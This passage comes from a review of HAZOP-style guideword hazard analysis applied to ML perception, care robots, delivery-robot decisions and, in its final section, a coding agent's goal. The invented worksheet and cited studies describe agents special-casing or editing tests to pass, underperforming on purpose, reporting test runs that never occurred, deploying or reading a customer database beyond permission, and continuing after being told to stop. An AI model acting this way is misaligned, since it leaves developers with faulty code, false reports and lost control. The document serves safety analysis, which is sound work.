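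| Algorithm state | Drift | Its performance degrades over time and it moves erratically | None fits well |
| Feature importance | Generalisation failure | It responds badly to an arrangement of obstacles it has not met before | Other than |

Chambers calls the worksheet "conceptual" and says that methods like this are only an initial step. Its five rows are illustrations rather than a finished method, but they clearly show the effect of adding guidewords of this kind.

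"Overconfidence" names a failure that whoever wrote the list already knew about, so a team that reads it out and writes down "the vehicle is overconfident" has only recalled that knowledge. Applying the standard guideword "more" to model confidence leads to the same deviation, and the other standard guidewords lead to different ones. With "less", the vehicle doubts every clear path and keeps stopping in the aisle. With "late", its confidence drops only after it has started the manoeuvre. With "reverse", it is most confident where it is least accurate. These examples are invented, but they take a minute to produce, and "overconfidence" would not have suggested any of them.

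Chambers's more useful addition may therefore be the parameter, model confidence. Process engineers might not think to list it, since pipes and valves have no equivalent. The ordinary guidewords work quite well on it once it is on the worksheet.

### Testing the additions

The table compares the four studies that applied guidewords.

| Study | Nodes | Standard guidewords used | Guidewords added | Result |
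|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zendel and colleagues | Stages in the path of light from source to algorithm | All eleven | Words for space and time, such as "where else" and "spatial periodic" | 947 entries, with higher error rates where hazards occur |
| Qi and colleagues | Parts of the vehicle, steps in development, blocks of the model | "No"; "part of", "less" and "more" with new meanings | "Wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed", "incapable" | Links from mistakes in development to failures of the vehicle |
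| Molloy and McDermid | Driving functions that rely on perception | All except "before" and "after" | "Intermittent" | 46 deviations for two driving functions |
| Chambers | Subsystems of a factory vehicle | None in the five rows | "Misinterpretation", "bias amplification", "overconfidence", "drift", "generalisation failure" | Five illustrative deviations |

One way to test a new guideword is to apply it to something its author did not have in mind. "Intermittent" passes this test. Molloy and McDermid adopted it for objects that appear and disappear, but it also made sense for speed, distance and lane curvature. "Drift" passes too, since a route, a sensor's calibration and the way operators use an override button can all drift. None of the standard guidewords is a good equivalent of "drift", because they are used to compare the system with its design intent at a given moment and don't draw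 attention to slow change. But "overconfidence" means nothing when applied to sensor input, and "generalisation failure" means little outside a learned model.

The test is whether a guideword can lead a team to a failure other than the one that inspired it. Coming from a known failure does not disqualify a guideword, and "intermittent" came from one too.

The guidewords that Qi and colleagues added work less well. "Incomplete", which they added for data values, overlaps with "part of", which they had already redefined as an incomplete definition or setting. "Wrong" is about as broad as "other than". For the settings that developers choose before training, their worksheet lists the deviation "wrong setting" and the latent hazard "inappropriate hyperparameter", which means the same thing.

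They also narrowed "more" and "less" to amounts of data at the lifecycle level, which has a drawback. One of the problems in their inner-level worksheet is that parts of a network can get stuck at an output of zero and stop learning. They attribute this to a learning rate that is too high, meaning that each training step changes the model too much, and record it under "wrong extracting". Applying "more" to the learning rate would have led to this problem directly, and applying "less" would have raised the opposite problem of a model that learns too slowly.

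"Perturbed" has a different weakness. Qi and colleagues define it as interference by an external attacker, which puts the cause in the deviation, a beginner's mistake that HAZOP trainers warn against. A software fault could corrupt the same data in the same way, and a team looking for attackers might not consider it. The worksheet lists "attacked" as the deviation, "data poisoning" as the threat and contaminated input data as the cause, so the three columns contain roughly the same information.

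### The case for concrete guidewords

The best defence of these additions is that they make the guidewords easier to use. Chambers wants a method for traditional engineers who work alongside AI specialists. An engineer used to conveyor belts may not know how to apply "more" to "model confidence", whereas "overconfidence" points them to a problem that specialists know about and they do not. Molloy and McDermid defend "intermittent" on similar grounds. They accept that a team could treat it as a special case of "no", but think that listing it encourages people to consider it.

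Known failures are also worth checking for. Molloy and McDermid point to civil aviation, where engineers keep lists of hazards for standard functions and extend them when a design changes. The Airbus A380, for example, has steerable landing gear, while many large airliners have wheels that swivel freely. Steering added the hazard of landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way. A similar list for common driving functions would save each manufacturer from starting from scratch.

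This defence works for a factory that wants a safe vehicle, because it makes no difference to the person in the aisle whether the team discovered a failure or remembered it. The distinction matters when deciding whether guidewords can generate categories of failure. If a team has "overconfidence" on its list and then reports overconfidence, the result is not evidence of the method's ability to find failures. Researchers who want to claim discoveries should therefore use the neutral guidewords first, record the results, and only then go through the named failures as a checklist.

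### The task itself

All of these studies take the machine's task as given and assess how well the machine performs it. The underwater vehicle is supposed to find its dock, the car to stay in its lane and the factory vehicle to deliver parts. No row in their worksheets covers the possibility that the system might competently pursue some other task. Molloy and McDermid recognise part of this limit. They say that methods focused on failure do not explicitly assess whether the intended function is safe, and they doubt whether the newer standards for assessing this can cope with increasingly complex systems.

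The studies also mostly leave out the parts of a system where a wrong goal could arise. Molloy and McDermid exclude machine learning used for decisions. Qi and colleagues' underwater vehicle plans its motion with deep reinforcement learning, but for reasons of space they analyse only its perception. A study of the motion planner would have had to consider whether its reward, unlike the one for OpenAI's racing boat, matched what the designers wanted.

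Chambers comes closest to identifying a failure of goals. His fault tree for the factory vehicle, a diagram that works backwards from a collision to its possible causes, includes an "inability to reconcile conflicting objectives", such as delivering quickly and keeping clear of people. None of the five guidewords in his worksheet leads to this cause.

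## Has anyone applied guidewords to an AI system's values or goals?

Researchers have applied guidewords to an AI system's values or goals only in part. They have used them to ask how a care robot might wrong the person it looks after, and to examine the points at which a delivery robot must choose between actions. In both cases they took the robot's purpose as given, as the studies of machine learning did. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system should do before anyone builds it, do start from a goal, but they use logic rather than guidewords to derive its failures.

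### Guidewords for ethical hazards

*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts HAZOP to find the ethical hazards of assistive robots, which help people with conditions such as frailty or dementia to keep living at home. An ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm such as a loss of privacy. The method is meant to be one that patients, relatives and members of the public can use without technical knowledge.

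EHAZOP has seven guidewords: "more", "less", "early", "late", "opposite", "in addition" and "never". The team applies them to each of the robot's functions, alone or together with a characteristic of the robot, such as its physical design or degree of autonomy. Each combination becomes a "what if" question, such as "What if the robot performs this function with less autonomy than the user expects?"

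EHAZOP's main change to ordinary HAZOP is that it measures deviations from what the user expects instead of what the designer intended. Menon and colleagues chose this baseline because the perception of an ethical hazard such as bias can do harm even if the robot is not biased. It also covers harms that an ordinary study would miss. For example, a robot that watches its user's face as specified follows its design intent but deviates from the expectations of a user who never realised it was watching. But expectations differ between users and change over time, and constant watching may still harm someone who has come to expect it.

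### What the workshops found

The first workshop used Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, in a house that the University of Hertfordshire keeps for robot research. The five participants were the paper's own authors, whose expertise included architecture, ethics and the analysis of narratives. They gave Ari three functions:

- reminding the user to take medication
- offering to set up a video call with a relative when the user seems lonely
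- suggesting stretching exercises when the user has not moved for a while, and commenting on how they do them.

They ran out of time before analysing the medication reminder, and used only some of the guidewords. The table shows five of their results.

| Guideword | Applied to | What might happen | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Video call | Ari wrongly decides that the user is lonely, and the user starts to believe it | Erosion of confidence |
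| More + autonomy | Video call | Ari learns when the user dislikes monitoring and stops, but the user thinks it is still watching | Deception |
| Opposite | Video call | Ari suggests company at a time when the user's culture calls for seclusion | Lack of respect for cultural diversity |
| More | Exercises | The user stops noticing stiffness without a prompt | Loss of human autonomy |
| Less | Physical design | Ari is smaller than expected and the user treats it as a toy | Deception |

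Menon and colleagues report 21 hazards under 12 different names, because they count a hazard again when it arises from another function or in a different way. Two of the hazards, erosion of confidence and "lack of associative control", do not appear in BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots. Lack of associative control means that the robot changes what the user associates with an activity. For example, if Ari offers a call only when the user seems lonely, the user may come to see socialising as a remedy for something bad instead of a pleasure.

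The participants recorded this hazard and the one about cultural diversity under "opposite", but neither involves the opposite of anything. In both cases Ari does its job, which is to notice that someone is alone and offer a call. The participants objected to an assumption behind the job, that being alone is a problem to solve. This is the closest the workshop came to questioning a robot's goal, and it is hard to see how the guideword prompted the objection.

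*X-HAZOP*, by Menon, Rainer and colleagues, adds the guideword "different" and reports a second workshop, held at a girls' school in Hatfield. Thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 spent half a day on the same three functions, with a smaller robot called Pepper. The combined list from both workshops has one more hazard missing from BS 8611, "cultural flattening", in which a user takes the robot's prompts as a norm to live up to and loses touch with their own culture. The pupils were quicker than the researchers to see that cultures place different values on stillness and silence. Menon and colleagues attribute this partly to the two groups' different backgrounds.

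Of the pupils who answered the question, 75 per cent thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. The hazards they had in mind were dehumanisation, cultural flattening and lack of privacy. Lack of privacy is surprising, because most of the researchers in the first workshop thought they could have found that hazard without the method. People are poor judges of what they would have thought of under other conditions, and neither workshop had a comparison group without guidewords. The hazards missing from BS 8611 show that the standard is incomplete, but a group that discussed the robot for half a day without guidewords might have found them too.

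### Guidewords or discussion?

Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, say they are more interested in the creative discussion that guidewords start than in "the rote use of the guidewords themselves". Everyone at the first workshop thought the discussion was the most useful part. Menon and Rainer therefore suggest that the facilitator mostly take notes in the later stages. The 2024 paper recommends letting participants move freely between guidewords instead of finishing one before starting the next. When asked about the method's strengths, the pupils rated teamwork at 97 per cent and the structured questions at 85 per cent.

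This may be good advice for running a workshop, but it gives up much of what distinguishes HAZOP from brainstorming. A HAZOP team can claim to be thorough because it has considered every useful cell of the grid, including the dull ones. A group that follows its own associations will find the hazards that interest it, and afterwards nobody can tell which cells it skipped. And if most of the hazards come from the discussion rather than the guidewords, some other way of starting a discussion might work just as well.

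Menon and Rainer also tested a related guideword method, CHAZOP, on short pieces of fiction by 11 writers. The method is meant to help people write clear descriptions of a robot for the ethical analysis. With fiction, applying "early" to the plot, for example, might lead a group to ask what would happen if readers learned a character's motives sooner. The writers found the method helpful. Since guidewords can start a useful conversation even about fiction, a useful conversation about an AI system's goal would not by itself show that the guidewords suit goals.

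According to the method's website, Stories and Computing, EHAZOP can also be applied to an AI without a body. The website lists ten guidewords and five aspects of a robot: functionality, physical design, preliminary interactions, movement and autonomy. None of these aspects is a goal, and a language model has no physical design or movement. The website also describes the purpose as finding out whether the hazards in BS 8611 are present, so a team that works this way is using guidewords to look for failures already on a list.

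### Deviations in a decision

An AI agent's goal shows mainly in what it chooses to do, so a method for analysing choices might come closer to analysing its goals. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) separates deciding from understanding. A robot understands something when it detects an object in its path, and it decides when it chooses how to respond.

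At each decision point, the analyst lists the robot's options and combines each one with the real state of the world and with what the robot believes about it. Osborne and colleagues tried this on robots that deliver packages in a university building. In one scenario, a robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its path and can continue, slow down, take another route or stop. The table shows some of the combinations.

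| Is there a blind corner? | Does the robot believe there is? | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Take another route | Correct decision |
| Yes | No | Take another route | Safe, but based on a mistake |
| No | Yes | Stop and wait | Possibly unsafe, because the stop is sudden |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Correct decision |

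A deviation here is a choice that is hazardous in the real situation, so continuing at the same speed is correct in one row of the table and causes a collision in another. The analyst doesn't need a guideword to find deviations, because the table covers every combination. But with *n* options and *k* conditions, each of which may be true or false and which the robot may believe or not, there are *n* × 4*ᵏ* combinations. Four options give 16 combinations with one condition and more than four million with ten, so the analyst has to decide which conditions are relevant.

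Osborne and colleagues then used the hazardous rows to pick out the steps in the robot's reasoning that could lead to a bad choice, and applied guidewords to only those steps in a HAZOP study. The whole process produced 32 safety requirements, three for the building's management system and the rest for the robots. As a check, they also applied Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML, to every step. This took a long time and filled 834 lines, but gave no further requirements for the robots.

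They call this a state explosion, although Guiochet considered more deviations than that for each of his three robots and found the effort acceptable. The comparison suggests that a full grid adds little once somebody has analysed the decisions. But it covers only one case, in a building the researchers could control, and the same team did both analyses.

In the row closest to misalignment, the robot knows about the corner and continues anyway. Its belief is correct, so the fault must lie in how it chooses. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), recommends the same analysis. In its medical example, an autonomous insulin pump registers a rise in a patient's blood sugar but keeps the dose unchanged.

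The analysis records that the pump could do this, but not why. The cause could be a programming error, or the pump could have learned to save insulin. Hawkins and colleagues leave the system's beliefs out of their definition of a hazardous scenario because they regard beliefs as possible causes. That makes sense for writing a safety requirement, since the pump must respond to rising blood sugar regardless of why it might fail to. It is less suitable for finding misalignment, because a pump with the wrong goal would make bad choices in many situations, and the analysis would list them as separate hazards without showing their common cause.

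The method also needs a complete list of options. A delivery robot can only change its speed or direction, but an AI agent with software tools can write a program, send an email or ask another system for help. Nobody can list everything it might do, so an analyst would need some way to think of the options that matter. Guidewords might help, but Osborne and colleagues did not use them this way.

### Deriving failures from a written goal

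Obstacle analysis starts from a goal and looks for conditions that would prevent it. van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, developed it because engineers' first statements of a goal tend to be too ideal. For example, the designers of a reviewing system for a scientific journal might want every review back within four weeks. That goal could fail if a reviewer has the wrong deadline in mind, the request gets lost, or the author's file doesn't open. Engineers who identify such obstacles can relax the goal, add another goal to deal with the obstacle, or give the task to somebody else.

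Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, state the definition formally, following earlier work by van Lamsweerde and Letier. Let *G* be the goal and *Dom* the known facts about the domain, such as physical laws. A condition *O* is an obstacle to *G* if it meets two requirements:

- **Obstruction:** {*O*, *Dom*} ⊨ ¬*G*. If *O* holds and the facts are true, it follows logically that the goal fails.
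- **Domain consistency:** {*O*, *Dom*} ⊭ false. *O* does not contradict the facts, so it could happen.

Their example, slightly simplified here, is a train that should stop whenever the signal is set to stop. The train stops only if the driver responds. Let *O*₁ be the condition that the signal is set to stop and the driver ignores it. The train then does not stop, so the goal fails. Nothing in the known facts rules out a driver who ignores signals, so *O*₁ meets both requirements. The train also stops only if the driver can see the signal, which gives a second obstacle, *O*₂, in which the signal is set to stop but fog hides it.

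There is also a test of whether the list of obstacles is complete:

{¬*O*₁, ¬*O*₂, …, ¬*O*ₙ, *Dom*} ⊨ *G*

In words, if none of the obstacles occurs, the facts guarantee that the goal is met. The two train obstacles fail this test if the engineers know only the two facts above, because those facts cover what the train needs in order to stop but not what is enough to make it stop. An alert driver with a clear view might still be unable to stop the train if, for instance, the brakes have failed.

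The engineers could make the list pass the test by stating as a fact that a train always stops when the driver sees the signal and responds. But this would assume that the brakes always work, and the test would not reveal the mistake. Alrajeh and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is limited by what is known about the domain.

They automated much of the search. Their software builds a model of everything the known facts allow, then looks for one sequence of events in which the goal fails and another in which it succeeds. A learning program proposes conditions present in the failure and absent from the success. An engineer selects the likely and serious ones and can add new facts. The cycle repeats until the list of conditions is complete.

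HAZOP has no comparable test, so a team has to judge whether its attributes and guidewords cover everything. But obstacle analysis finds only the ways a goal can fail as written. If the train stops a kilometre before the signal, or stops and opens its doors on the wrong side, it has still stopped, so the goal is met. The guidewords "early" and "as well as" would prompt a team to consider both cases. Obstacle analysis could find them only if somebody first wrote a goal about where the train stops and another about its doors.

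Obstacle analysis therefore depends even more heavily than HAZOP on a good statement of the goal. It would also be harder to apply to an AI agent, because *Dom* would have to include facts about how the trained model behaves. Engineers can state with some confidence what a train needs in order to stop, but developers have few comparable facts about what a model will do in a new situation, so they could rarely prove that the goal would be met.

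### Hazard analysis in AI safety research

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose that AI researchers borrow concepts from industrial safety. They are concerned with existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's potential, and think that the literature on these risks analyses hazards in a rudimentary way. One concept they borrow is a formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

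The multiplication signs only mean that the three factors interact. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous substances, exposure by building its plant away from homes, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika assign areas of AI research to the same factors. Alignment research makes the system less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness research reduces vulnerability.

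The formula helps people decide what to do about a known hazard, but not find new ones, and the paper's overview of risk analysis contains no guidewords. Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight speculative hazards, including faulty objectives, deception and power-seeking, but they describe these as commonplace in discussions of existential risk and did not derive them systematically. AI safety researchers have also discussed other industrial tools, such as the risk matrix, which ranks hazards that have already been identified by likelihood and severity.

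Hendrycks and Mazeika also criticise older analysis methods for assuming that a root cause sets off a chain of events that ends in failure. They argue that in complex systems causes can be indirect or reinforce each other, and that factors such as competitive pressure and a company's attitude to safety can matter as much as any component. The criticism partly applies to HAZOP. A worksheet can list several causes for one deviation, but each row runs in one direction, from causes to consequences.

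Participants in the first EHAZOP workshop had the same problem. They thought inappropriate trust, erosion of confidence and dehumanisation were closely linked. For example, a user who trusts the robot too much may doubt their own feelings and then rely on the robot even more. An ordinary worksheet would put these hazards on separate rows, so the participants wanted EHAZOP to also record the links between them.

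## What does a guideword study of an AI agent's goal produce?

A guideword study of an AI agent's goal produces a list of behaviours that depart from what the developer wanted, each described in enough detail to look for. The list depends heavily on how the team words the goal. In the example below, changing one phrase removes from the list a form of cheating that researchers have measured in recent coding agents.

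The example is invented, because nobody seems to have published a full study of this kind for an AI agent. Its counts only illustrate the method. Several of the behaviours do occur in real agents, though, and some researchers have measured how often.

### The task and its design intent

An online shop delivers orders of £50 or more free and charges £4 for delivery on smaller ones. After a change to its program, the shop charges £4 on every order. The developers keep the program's files and their history in a repository, along with tests that each run part of the program and compare the result with the right answer. Three tests, for orders of £50, £60 and £80, now fail.

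A developer tells an AI agent to make the failing tests pass by fixing the code, not to deploy anything, to report what it did, and then to stop. Deploying means putting a new version of the program on the live website.

The node is the agent's goal for this session. The team describes it with six attributes and writes down the intent for each.

| Attribute | Design intent | Source |
|---|---|---|
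| Objective pursued | Repair the code so that the three failing tests pass | Instruction |
| Scope of action | Change only the source files that the repair needs, and leave deployment alone | Mostly the instruction |
| Resources and permissions used | Use the repository and the test program for up to an hour, and ask before installing anything | Added by the team |
| Effort and ability shown | Work as well as it can throughout | Added by the team |
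| Report to the user | After the last change, list every change, every test result and anything unsolved | Instruction, with detail added |
| Stopping and acceptance of correction | Stop when the tests pass or the repair proves impossible, and stop or change course at once if the developer asks | Instruction, with detail added |

The developer did not mention effort or installing software, so the team had to supply the intent for both. This is normal in industry too. According to IEC (2001), most written design intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions, and the team should consider the rest.

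With an AI agent, however, the additions are guesses about what one person wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "handle" a request for payment. The user might want the agent to pay, refuse or ask first. The paper counts it as misalignment if the agent acts on one reading without checking. A HAZOP team makes a similar mistake in its study if it picks one reading without asking the developer.

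Other attributes could also have been chosen instead of these six, and IEC accepts that the choice is partly subjective. She and colleagues examine one tool call at a time and ask whether the agent chose the wrong tool, gave it the wrong values, or acted on an unjustified reading of the request. Those attributes would suit a study in which each action is a node, but they would be less useful for finding an incomplete report or a late stop, which concern the whole session.

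### All eleven guidewords for the objective

Six attributes and eleven guidewords give a grid of 66 cells. The table shows the eleven cells for the objective. Each entry describes only what the agent does, because a phrase such as "hides its ability" implies a motive and would discourage the team from considering other causes.

| Guideword | What the agent does | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| No | It reads the files, changes nothing and ends the session | Meaningful |
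| More | It repairs the fault, then keeps reworking the delivery code to handle currencies the shop does not accept | Meaningful |
| Less | It gets the £60 and £80 tests to pass and treats the work as finished while the £50 test still fails | Meaningful |
| As well as | It repairs the fault and also sets about speeding up the checkout pages | Meaningful |
| Part of | (a) It gets the tests to pass without repairing the fault, by making delivery free on orders of exactly £50, £60 and £80; (b) it repairs the fault but leaves the tests failing, because they still load an old copy of the code | Meaningful |
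| Reverse | (a) It changes the tests to expect a £4 charge, so it fits the tests to the code instead of the code to the tests; (b) it changes the code so that more tests fail | Meaningful |
| Other than | It leaves the fault alone and reorganises the repository's folders | Meaningful |
| Early | Nothing, because the intent contains no starting time | Meaningless |
| Late | It carries on with the repair after the developer has withdrawn the task | Duplicate of "late" + stopping |
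| Before | It changes the code before finding out why the tests fail | Meaningful |
| After | It starts the repair after reporting that the work is done | Duplicate of "before" + report |

Eight cells are meaningful, two are duplicates and one is meaningless. The IEC advises listing every sensible interpretation of a combination. "Part of" and "reverse" each have two, so the eight cells contain ten deviations.

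The first reading of "part of" matters most in practice. With that change, a customer who spends £70 still pays for delivery, although every test passes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents pass tests without following the specification. They altered the tests in existing sets of programming tasks so that only a program that departed from the specification could pass. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one set.

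Zhong and colleagues found that the agents used four methods:

- editing the tests, although the instructions forbade it
- writing a special case for the test's input
- returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with
- keeping track of earlier calls, so that the same question gets a different answer the second time.

Editing the tests belongs under "reverse" and the other three under "part of". A team could easily fill in the "part of" cell without thinking of the object that equals everything. The guideword leads to a type of behaviour, but the team still needs programming knowledge to think of the specific tricks.

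The cell that best describes an agent also varies between studies. On one set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that the Claude models they studied cheated mainly by editing the tests. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave newer Claude models a related set of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, every time with a special case. Claude Opus 5.5 passed five of 180 and Claude Haiku 5.5 two of 120, and none of the three models left an edited test behind. The two studies used different tasks, so the difference between older and newer models may be smaller than it looks.

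"Reverse" is useful here, although IEC marks it "Normally not relevant" in its examples for programmable electronics. In a repair, the developer wants the code to change until it satisfies the tests, and the reverse is changing the tests to fit the code. Payments also have a direction. She and colleagues describe an agent that sends $30 to someone called Daniel when the user asked it to request $30 from him.

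The guideword "before" describes a common failure. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a 2026 benchmark of coding agents, found, partly through manual inspection, that agents tend to act before they have read the parts of the repository that their change depends on.

The other three guidewords for time and order added nothing new. Guiochet got a similar result when he applied guidewords to the conditions of a factory robot's tasks. The analyst found an interpretation for "other than" in all 95 cases considered, but for "late" in only three of 39.

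### Selected cells for the other attributes

The next table gives two or three of the more informative cells for each of the other five attributes. All are meaningful except "more" applied to effort.

| Attribute | Guideword | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of action | More | It changes source files that the repair does not need |
| Scope of action | As well as | It repairs the code and also deploys it to the live website |
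| Scope of action | Other than | It makes the right repair in the wrong copy of the program |
| Resources and permissions | More | It runs the full set of tests hundreds of times and uses up the day's computing budget |
| Resources and permissions | As well as | It uses the access it has and also a password from a settings file, with which it reads the customer database |
| Resources and permissions | Before | It installs a software package, then asks for approval |
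| Effort and ability | More | It takes far more steps than the repair needs (duplicate of "more" + resources) |
| Effort and ability | Less | It shows less ability than it has, and leaves a fault of a kind that it repairs elsewhere |
| Report | Part of | It reports that the tests pass but not how it got them to pass |
| Report | As well as | It reports what it did, plus a test run that never took place |
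| Report | Before | It reports success when the repair and the test run are still to come |
| Stopping and correction | Part of | It stops editing when the developer asks, but leaves a process running in the background |
| Stopping and correction | Reverse | It changes the developer's corrections back |
| Stopping and correction | Late | It edits three more files after the developer has told it to stop |

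Applying "as well as" to scope gives a failure that researchers already call overeager behaviour. *SNARE* (2026) defines it as completing the stated task and also performing unauthorised actions. It adds that such a session passes the usual benchmarks for coding agents, because they check only whether the agent completed the task.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* measured several of these behaviours in agents that still appeared to complete their tasks. On coding tasks, the highest rate of changing surrounding code that should have been left alone was 21.5 per cent, and the highest rate of wasting resources was 35 per cent. The agents rarely changed the way other programs call the code, with rates below 5 per cent in almost every case. The grid doesn't show these differences in frequency, so a team has to get them from measurements or experience.

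"Less ability" is the hardest cell to check. If the agent leaves the fault in place, the developer can't tell from one session whether the agent could have repaired it. An agent can't literally show more ability than it has, so for "more" the team can use only the "effort" half of the attribute.

### From a cell to a category

The entry "part of the report is missing" is too vague to use because it covers both an agent that omits a spelling correction from its report and one that omits a deployment. To make it a usable category, the team needs to add the condition under which the behaviour matters, its consequence, and an observable sign.

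Suppose the agent has made delivery free on orders of exactly £50, £60 and £80. It reports that all the tests pass but doesn't say how it made them pass. The condition is that the agent has passed the tests without repairing the fault and nobody has asked for a full account. The consequence is that the developer accepts the change, and customers with other large orders keep paying £4. The sign is a special case that appears in the record of changes but not in the report.

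Asking the model for a report makes a large difference. Ghosh collected 55 sessions in which Claude models had written a special case to pass an impossible test. When he asked for a final report on what the model had changed and why, the model disclosed the special case in all 55. Before he asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 sessions. However, they mostly wrote no messages during the work, so the guideword "no" (no report) fits many of these sessions better than "part of" (an incomplete report).

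The table does the same for five other cells. The conditions and consequences are invented.

| Cell | Condition | Consequence | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of + objective | The tests cover only a few inputs | The program gives wrong answers for all other inputs | New code that applies only to the tested inputs |
| As well as + scope | The agent's login also allows deployment | Customers receive a change that nobody has reviewed | A deployment under the agent's account |
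| Before + permissions | Approval takes longer than installation | The package is already running when the developer refuses it | An installation time earlier than the time of approval |
| Less + ability | The task belongs to a particular type, such as security repairs | The developer underestimates the agent and plans accordingly | Success on equally hard tasks of other types |
| Late + stopping | The request to stop arrives during a long series of commands | Files change after the developer thinks they are settled | Edits timed after the request |

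A few of these signs already have close equivalents in work on real agents. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, lists signs to look for in an agent's work. One is that the agent reports in its final message that the tests pass when the record contains no passing run. Another is new code that takes effect exactly where the reported fault begins. A third is a test written by the agent that cannot fail, for instance because it checks that a value equals itself. *FrogNano* notes that such a test may be an honest mistake, so it is evidence of what the agent did but not of why.

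The team also has to decide what to name each category after. Guiochet's worksheets have separate columns for the deviation, its effect on the robot's task and its effect in the real world, and he found that an entry in any of the three could count as a hazard. He mostly used the real-world effect because he wanted a list of harms to prevent. Here, many of the 25 cells have the same real-world effect, customers using faulty software, so naming categories after the deviation works better because it keeps different behaviours apart.

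### Sorting the cells

The two tables cover 25 of the 66 cells. Of these, 21 are meaningful, three are duplicates and one is meaningless. This rate of 84 per cent may not hold for the whole grid, because the 14 cells outside the objective were chosen for being informative. The objective is the only attribute whose cells were not selected this way. Eight of its eleven cells are meaningful, but one attribute is too few to generalise from.

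Another analyst could get different totals from the same 25 cells. One who cares mainly about what shows up in the agent's record might merge three more pairs:

- Speeding up the checkout pages ("as well as" + objective) means changing files that the repair does not need ("more" + scope).
- Leaving a process running ("part of" + stopping) is a way of stopping late.
- Claiming a test run that never took place ("as well as" + report) looks the same to the developer as reporting success too soon ("before" + report).

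An analyst who prefers to keep cells separate might make the opposite changes. "Early" is meaningful for the objective if the developer has scheduled the agent to start at night, when nobody is using the repository. Carrying on with a withdrawn task differs from ignoring a request to stop if the developer withdrew the task in a message that the agent had no reason to read. Taking too many steps can waste the developer's time even if it uses very little computing power.

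| | Original sorting | Analyst who merges | Analyst who separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 21 | 18 | 24 |
| Duplicate | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Meaningless | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The analysts agree on what the agent might do and differ only in how they count it. The number of failure categories found with guidewords therefore means little unless the researchers publish how they sorted the results. IEC distinguishes full recording, which covers every combination, from recording by exception, which covers only the problems. Full recording is cumbersome, but readers need it to see which combinations the team dropped or merged.

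Analysts can also disagree about whether a behaviour is a deviation at all. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the agents can reach every app in a test environment, but the user's task determines which ones they may change. The graders never penalise an agent for logging in to the other apps or reading them, only for trying to write to them. Under that rule, reading the customer database with a password from a settings file would not count as a deviation, though the shop's developer would probably consider it one.

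The cell for "more" applied to scope also depends on judgement, because a repair may need changes in a second file. The grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) distinguish such necessary side effects from an expansion of scope. Under these instructions, "fix the build" gives the agent more latitude than "fix this test". Extra changes also count less against the agent if it asked first, or if it clearly disclosed the change and how to undo it. Disclosure helps only if the developer can reverse the action, so it would cover an edit to a second file but not an email to the shop's customers.

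The size of the grid is also flexible. Effort and ability are really two attributes, and separating them would give 77 cells instead of 66. One of the new cells, "more ability", would be meaningless.

### Two ways of wording the objective

So far the objective has been "repair the code so that the tests pass". If the team shortened this to "make the tests pass", the agent could still do all the same things, but the team would classify some of them differently.

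| What the agent does | "Make the tests pass" | "Repair the code so that the tests pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Makes delivery free on orders of exactly £50, £60 and £80 | No deviation | Part of |
| Changes the tests to expect a £4 charge | No deviation | Reverse |
| Repairs the fault, but the tests still load the old code and fail | Other than | Part of |
| Deletes the three tests | Other than | Other than |
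| Repairs the fault, and the tests pass | No deviation | No deviation |

The shorter wording also changes which cells have a distinct meaning. "Part of" can now mean only that some tests pass, which duplicates "less". "Before" loses its meaning because making a test pass, unlike repairing something, doesn't imply first finding out what is wrong. "Reverse" keeps only its second reading, that the agent makes more tests fail. The number of distinct deviations for the objective falls from ten to six.

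Other attributes can make up for some of the loss. Changing the tests is still a deviation from the intended scope, which allows changes only to source files. But the special case is in a source file, so if the agent also lists it in the report, it departs from none of the six intents and no longer appears in the grid. Ghosh observed this behaviour in all 39 impossible tasks that Sonnet 5.5 passed without an added warning.

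The longer wording also has a gap. Suppose a fourth failing test mistakenly expects free delivery on an order of £45, contrary to the shop's rule, and the developer asks for all four tests to pass. If the agent repaired the fault and added a special case for £45, it would have repaired the code and made the tests pass, so the team would find no deviation. If it repaired the fault, left the £45 test failing and reported the mistake, the team would find a deviation, although most developers would prefer this result. To classify both cases correctly, the team would have to write something like "make the code follow the delivery rule, and report any test that contradicts it".

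The team's statement of intent is separate from the agent's instruction. Rewording the statement changes only which behaviours count as deviations, while rewording the instruction can change what the agent does. Zhong and colleagues gave agents tasks with contradictory tests and tried four instructions, each of which told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest instruction asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 per cent of the tasks.

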